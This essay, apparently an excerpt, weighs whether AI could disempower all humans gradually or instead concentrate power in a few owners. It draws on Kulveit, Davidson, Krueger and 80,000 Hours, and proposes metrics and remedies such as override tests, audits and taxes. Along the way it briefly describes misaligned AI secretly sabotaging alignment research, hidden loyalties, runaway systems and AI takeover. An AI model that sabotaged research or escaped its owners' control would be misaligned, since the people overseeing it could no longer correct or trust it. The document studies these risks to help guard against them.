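| Added premise | Does it need misaligned AI? | What happens if AI obeys its owner |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems bargain for themselves | Yes if they refuse to work; no if people choose to give them property | They have no wish to use their leverage against the owner |
| Title parts from control | Only for the loss to reach everyone | Control moves to managers, officials or legislators |
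| Competition punishes oversight | Only for the loss to reach everyone | The least cautious owners gain |
| AI-made culture changes what owners want | No | Owners may give up control willingly |

Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and they apply the term to economies and states as well as to AI. By that definition, companies could build perfectly obedient AI and still be part of a misaligned economy.

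Kulveit proposed a fairly modest standard under which an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He thinks all humans could still lose influence under this standard, but accepts that they would not if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after long, well-informed reflection. Davidson thinks even the modest standard would remove most of the danger, because people in power could ask such systems where events were heading and tell them to change course. But the standard is based on the developer's wants, and a developer may want things that the owner, the customer or the public does not.

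Krueger mainly worries that safe AI will perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competing companies would use misaligned systems even though researchers knew how to align them. He also fears that some people will deliberately build AI that seeks power and hand control to it. Davidson also accepts that competition could push people to rely on misaligned AI. They disagree mainly about whether owners would knowingly keep using such systems until it was too late to stop.

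Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could set millions of very fast AI researchers to work on the problem. If those researchers were reasonably well aligned, they would make the next generation better aligned, and that generation would do the same for the one after it. If they were badly misaligned, they might pretend to help while sabotaging the work, and humans would face the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He allows that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex, in which case slight misalignment could last.

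He guesses that all humans losing power after researchers have solved technical alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud puts the chance of a future that destroys almost everything he values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but this includes disasters caused by misaligned AI. He thinks humans will most likely lose some of their influence gradually, then lose the rest through an alignment failure or a much faster takeover.

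## Whether loss by all humans is a separate claim from concentrated power

Davidson had to count the two outcomes as separate events to call one ten times less likely than the other. Other people combine them. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter gave a probability of about 40% to a single category that covered gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. That forecast could come true whether a few people hold power or no humans do.

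The meaning of "gradual disempowerment" has also drifted since 2025. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez list the gradual disempowerment "of citizens" among AI's risks, which is consistent with ministers and company owners keeping their power. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* counts gradual disempowerment as part of the discussion of concentrated power and assumes that AI reliably obeys its operators. If the term means only concentrated power, bargaining theory already covers it. Loss by all humans is a separate claim only if it involves a different outcome or cause, or calls for different remedies.

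### Who could still change course

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defines the problem as a small number of people ending up with the power to make all the important decisions about the future. Under this definition, some humans hold power even in the most extreme case. Gradual disempowerment overlaps heavily with this problem, but also includes futures in which AI systems hold the power and, at the extreme, no human does.

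The definitions therefore differ, but 80,000 Hours accepts that the two outcomes can't be sharply separated, because many scenarios involve some of both. For example, a president might be able to have anyone arrested but be unable to change how AI systems run the economy.

Part of the difficulty is that "control" is vague. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) considers how people might permanently lose power even while they can still shut down their AIs. David Manheim replied that people can't lose control they never had, and that writers rarely define the term. Under a very weak definition, humanity has control if whatever all humans agree on happens. A stronger definition would require a majority to get its way, but even in a democracy today, a majority can't reliably close a particular data centre, because the law protects its owner.

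Manheim was criticising the idea of disempowerment, but his extreme standard separates the two outcomes well. Suppose everyone alive wants a data centre closed. If a dictator controls it, it closes, because he wants that too, but if no human can direct the systems that run it, it stays open. By this standard, humanity keeps control under any human dictator and loses it only if all humans have lost influence.

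A pensioner without a vote might not care whether a few humans or machines hold power, since she has no influence either way. But a human ruler needs food and clean air, so he has some reason to preserve the conditions that keep her alive, unless he can preserve them for himself alone. He could also be cruel in ways that indifferent machines would not be. 80,000 Hours doesn't think either outcome is obviously much worse than the other.

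### What the two claims have in common

According to 80,000 Hours, power could become concentrated because people use AI to seize institutions, because a few actors become rich enough to influence or bypass them, or because most people can no longer tell what is happening and organise against it. One of the economic causes it lists is a government losing its financial reason to serve citizens, which is also central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states.

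Davidson grants that this process works very differently from a coup, though the result may resemble a power grab. Nobody has to plan it, because the people at the top can let markets, competition and cultural change run their course. For example, a finance minister might cut university budgets a little every year because graduates no longer bring in much tax, and her successors might do the same. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a distinct cause, but on his account the outcome is still concentrated power.

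Davidson concludes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the idea is a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration, but not an important risk distinct from them. He had not heard of a version that doesn't depend crucially on misaligned AI, disempowers all humans, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. Krueger objected that the plausibility condition is too strict, since a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. Davidson agreed to qualify the statement.

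Krueger also called dependence on misalignment a very weak condition, because he thinks today's systems are already misaligned. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but if misaligned AI removes the owners, their loss is part of the broader worry about misaligned AI, not a separate danger.

A better defence came from a commenter on Davidson's post, who argued that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while people remained economically indispensable. Another participant agreed, noting that terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. Suppose the AI that manages a country's freight gives food too little priority. If the economy depends on human labour, hungry drivers and engineers stop turning up, output falls, and someone has to correct the mistake within days. If machines do those jobs, output holds up and the mistake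 can continue. Losing economic value and having misaligned AI are therefore far more dangerous together than apart, and studying only one of them will lead people to underestimate the danger. But the owner of the freight system could still correct the mistake if he noticed and cared, so the argument better explains why other people become more vulnerable than how he loses control.

The boldest claim is that owners could lose control even of AI that does what it should. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi expects people to voluntarily hand AI systems more and more power until the systems control the future, even if each system is aligned to its user and developer. In the LessWrong discussion of Kulveit and colleagues, Steve Byrnes suggested that this might happen because people want conflicting things. An owner may want to keep her company for decades and also want her assistant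 to stop giving her gloomy forecasts at breakfast. An assistant that respects the second wish is following her preferences, even if she later loses the company, so her regret wouldn't prove that it was misaligned.

Byrnes also argued the other side, though he didn't settle the matter. Developers could train AI to favour the preferences that people endorse after reflection, and such an assistant would insist on the warning. But it would also change what its owner wanted, which fits badly with the idea that she is in charge.

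If Byrnes's pessimistic argument is right, all humans could lose influence by getting what they asked for, without a coup or a disobedient machine. But for that to happen, almost every owner would have to make the same mistake. Another participant in the discussion, borrowing from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argued that only people who refuse good advice would lose influence. If only 1% took the advice, humans might keep a hundredth of the control they could have had, and that control would be concentrated among the few who listened.

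### Whether concentration would come first

Both predictions can be true if owners gain power first and lose it later. The more important question is whether concentrating power in owners would make the later loss by all humans more likely.

Davidson thinks concentrated power would make it less likely that all humans lose power. When he built the strongest case he could for that outcome, he left out a stage in which a small elite ruled, because he found it hard to argue that such an elite would then lose power. A few people can reach an agreement more easily than hundreds of companies can. 80,000 Hours likewise accepts that a single AI developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety, although the struggle to become that developer might lead everyone to take greater risks.

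Whether having more AI owners raises or lowers the risk that all humans lose control depends on whether the other owners could contain one runaway system. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance a year of permanently losing control of his systems. With 20 independent owners, the chance that at least one of them loses control is about 18% a year, compared with 1% for a single owner. If one runaway system could overpower all the others, 20 owners would be far more dangerous than one. If the other 19 owners could contain it, all 20 would have to fail before humans lost control, and the chance of that over a decade is practically zero. Real owners wouldn't fail independently, since many would use similar models and face the same competitive pressures, so the actual risk probably lies between these extremes.

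Concentrated power could also lead to total loss through the ruler's own choices. One reply to Davidson accepted that the very rich could keep humanity alive for a small part of their fortunes, but doubted that they would always want to. A ruler might prefer a simulation of humanity's greatest moments, or a new kind of AI that he thought represented the best of humanity. In a world with many powerful people, others could stop him.

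80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently. Suppose a dictator dies after giving the AI instructions that nobody may change, and it follows them faithfully for centuries. The AI is aligned with the dictator, but no living person can redirect it, even if everyone alive agrees. This comes close to a route Davidson had not found, in which all living humans lose influence without misaligned AI. It requires a dictator who wants no heir with the power to change his instructions, and AI that can keep following them. In this case, power is concentrated first, and all living humans lose influence afterward.

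### Observations that would separate them

A falling share of income for workers and a parliament that nobody listens to are consistent with both predictions. To tell the predictions apart, researchers would have to look at whether AI owners gain political voice or lose it.

The most direct check is whether owners can reverse what their systems decide. A bank could choose 50 decisions its AI made, order the opposite, and record how many it managed to undo, how long this took and how much money it lost. If the owner fails, the next test is whether a manager, regulator or minister could do it. Concentrated power requires someone who can, and one human who can reliably overrule the systems in some area is enough to refute loss by all humans there. A bank could run this exercise now, but only on its own systems, and a system might obey in a drill yet be much harder to overrule when billions depended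 on it.

AI systems could also hold assets of their own. They legally own almost nothing at present, so a register of legal owners would offer reassurance but almost no useful information. The important measure is how much money they can spend without anyone's approval. Even a small share could matter a lot. Christiano's example, quoted in the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues, is AI that holds 1% of resources and spends all of it on influencing the long-term future. If humans spend only a tenth of their 99% that way, the AI supplies about 9% of the total. But AI-held assets don't prove that humans have lost, because a system could manage money faithfully for a person, as a trustee does.

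A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper wrote in the same discussion that the assumption about AI rights was probably the most important of those protecting humans, and the first that would start to break down. If so, a law letting AI systems own property would be an early and easily observed warning.

The hardest check is whether owners' stated aims predict what happens. Suppose researchers record what owners want on 200 decisions, and separately predict what systems would do if they only pursued profit. The owners' wishes match the prediction on 160 decisions, and all 160 turn out as expected. On the other 40, owners get their way twice. Their aims match the outcome in 81% of cases, but they have almost no influence, because they mostly wanted what would have happened anyway. If they had gotten their way on 30 of the 40, they would clearly have influence. Gilens and Page had the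 same difficulty separating the influence of ordinary Americans from that of the rich.

Researchers would have to record these aims in advance and keep the old records. If AI advisers gradually persuade an owner to want whatever they are doing, her current aims will predict outcomes perfectly, but her aims from ten years ago might not. She may also have changed her mind for good reasons, so this check would be hard to interpret even with excellent data.

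### What the proposed metrics can show

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements for the economy, culture and politics. Most would show that people were losing influence, but not whether a few of them were gaining it.

| Proposed metric | If a few people hold power | If no human can steer | Can researchers measure it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Falls | Falls | Yes, from national accounts |
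| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Rises | Rises | Not from standard accounts, which have no such category |
| Major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Could rise | Rises | Only through surveys or company records |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Could stay low | Probably rises | Partly, if companies share payment records |
| Popular content that AI mainly creates | Rises | Rises | Roughly, since much of it carries no label |
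| Complexity of legislation | Could go either way | Probably rises | Yes, but length and difficulty are crude measures |
| Effect of democratic processes on policy | Falls | Falls | Yes, slowly and with much dispute |

Estimates of even the best-established of these, the labour share, differ. Kulveit and colleagues put the American share at around 60%, while the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* gives about 55% without naming a country. The gap is large enough to hide several years of gradual change unless researchers use one definition consistently.

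Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of how well AI can influence people emotionally, write persuasively or invent ideologies. The LessWrong post cites a UK government study that has already tested persuasion and found AI models more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. This result doesn't show whether owners are gaining power or all humans are losing it, because an owner could use a persuasive system on voters, and the same system could persuade the owner.

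Unsupervised spending is the most useful item on the list for separating the two claims, and it would be more useful if companies recorded whether anyone could have stopped each payment and whether anyone tried. The paper doesn't propose a direct test of whether owners can overrule their systems. This is a serious gap because Kulveit's reply to Davidson depends heavily on people keeping formal powers they can no longer use.

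### Money for everyone

If the problem is that a few people own everything, an obvious answer is to give everyone a share. Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest each year. People would then no longer need the government to redistribute money every year.

At a return of 4%, the fund would need $500,000 per person to pay each one $20,000 a year. For some 260 million American adults, that is $130 trillion, about four times what the American economy now produces in a year. A fast-growing AI economy might offer much higher returns, and at 20% the fund would need $26 trillion. Either way, people would probably depend on government payments for years while the fund was being built up.

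Kulveit and colleagues warn about this dependence on the state. They call it shifting the burden, because redistribution makes up for a failure of the economy by leaving people more exposed to a failure of government.

Davidson's plan reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A government can stop a monthly payment by leaving it out of the budget, but to take people's investments it would have to confiscate property from millions of voters, who would notice. However, the same government enforces the property rights and sets the rules on withdrawals. The plan is a good remedy for concentrated wealth but a poor one for loss by all humans, because if nobody can direct the companies any more, equal shares would give everyone an equal claim on businesses that no human controls.

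A token tax has similar limits. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on the tokens customers buy. The country where the customer lives would collect it, wherever the model runs, which would help countries without AI companies. Cloud providers would check companies' token counts against their own logs. If that failed, the government could charge the typical amount for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors could inspect the model's workings. For now only inspection would work, because researchers haven't solved the technical problems with the other two methods.

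The tax would spare AI that businesses use in production, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. This makes economic sense, but it exempts the uses that matter most for human control. A company that replaced its whole board with AI would pay nothing extra, even though a household would pay tax on a chatbot's holiday advice. The tax would also make the government more dependent on AI revenue, which Irwin and colleagues fear. Passing it early, as they propose, might give citizens a legal claim to the money but wouldn't give the government a reason to honour it. The tax might do more good through its record-keeping, since counts of token use would help fill the gap in the figures on AI's share of the economy, although companies that ran models on their own computers would be missing from the cloud providers' logs.

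Kulveit and colleagues would use some of the revenue from taxing AI to subsidise human participation in important sectors. This could preserve skills and keep people involved in decisions. But if the government pays for work it doesn't need, a strike saves it money. The subsidy would strengthen workers' bargaining position only if their jobs gave them real authority, such as the power to block a decision.

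### Keeping people in charge

Limits on what AI systems may own would do very little about concentrated wealth, because the humans who already own companies would keep them. But the limits would help protect humans as a whole from losing power, and the two sides of the debate largely agree on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, and Davidson would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

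Requiring human oversight can limit concentrated power, but if an owner appoints every reviewer, it protects the owner instead. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* suggests requiring several parties to approve important actions, which would make it harder for one person to misuse a system. This requirement would also give human reviewers the power to refuse, partly replacing the power that soldiers and officials used to have.

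Oversight puts careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, so Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI as stopgaps that need international agreement and that companies will try to evade. Davidson objects for a different reason. He favours handing decisions to AI once there is strong evidence that it is aligned. A rule that let people delegate decisions but kept their power to take them back might satisfy both sides, if it could be enforced.

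Both sides also like AI delegates that would represent citizens' interests, and a faithful delegate would help against either outcome. It could warn a voter that a bill would weaken her rights, or a shareholder that his company no longer answered to anyone. But 80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers may be subtly biased towards the companies that build them, even if nobody intended it. If everyone in a country had a delegate from the same company, power there could be among the most concentrated in history. Citizens would need a choice of suppliers and independent audits.

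Audits are useful under either diagnosis, because an auditor searching for hidden goals might find a secret loyalty whether an executive planted it or it arose by accident in training. 80,000 Hours points out that audits would make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives.

The remedies conflict most sharply over how many people should have powerful AI. To prevent concentration, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best systems widely where this is safe and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Each new owner makes it harder for one person to rule, but also adds a competitor who might cut back on oversight and another party whose agreement everyone needs. A government that feared only the loss of control by all humans might prefer three closely supervised AI companies to three hundred, while one that feared only dictatorship might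 prefer the reverse. This conflict between remedies shows that the two claims are separate.

They also differ over timing. Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because he expects people to have time to respond. He considers coups and AI takeover more urgent because it may be too late to resist them once they are obvious. But rules about who owns AI and who can overrule it need support from legislators, and ordinary voters have the most influence over legislators while the economy still depends on voters' labor. Waiting may lead to a better plan, but by then most people may have lost the power to get it adopted.
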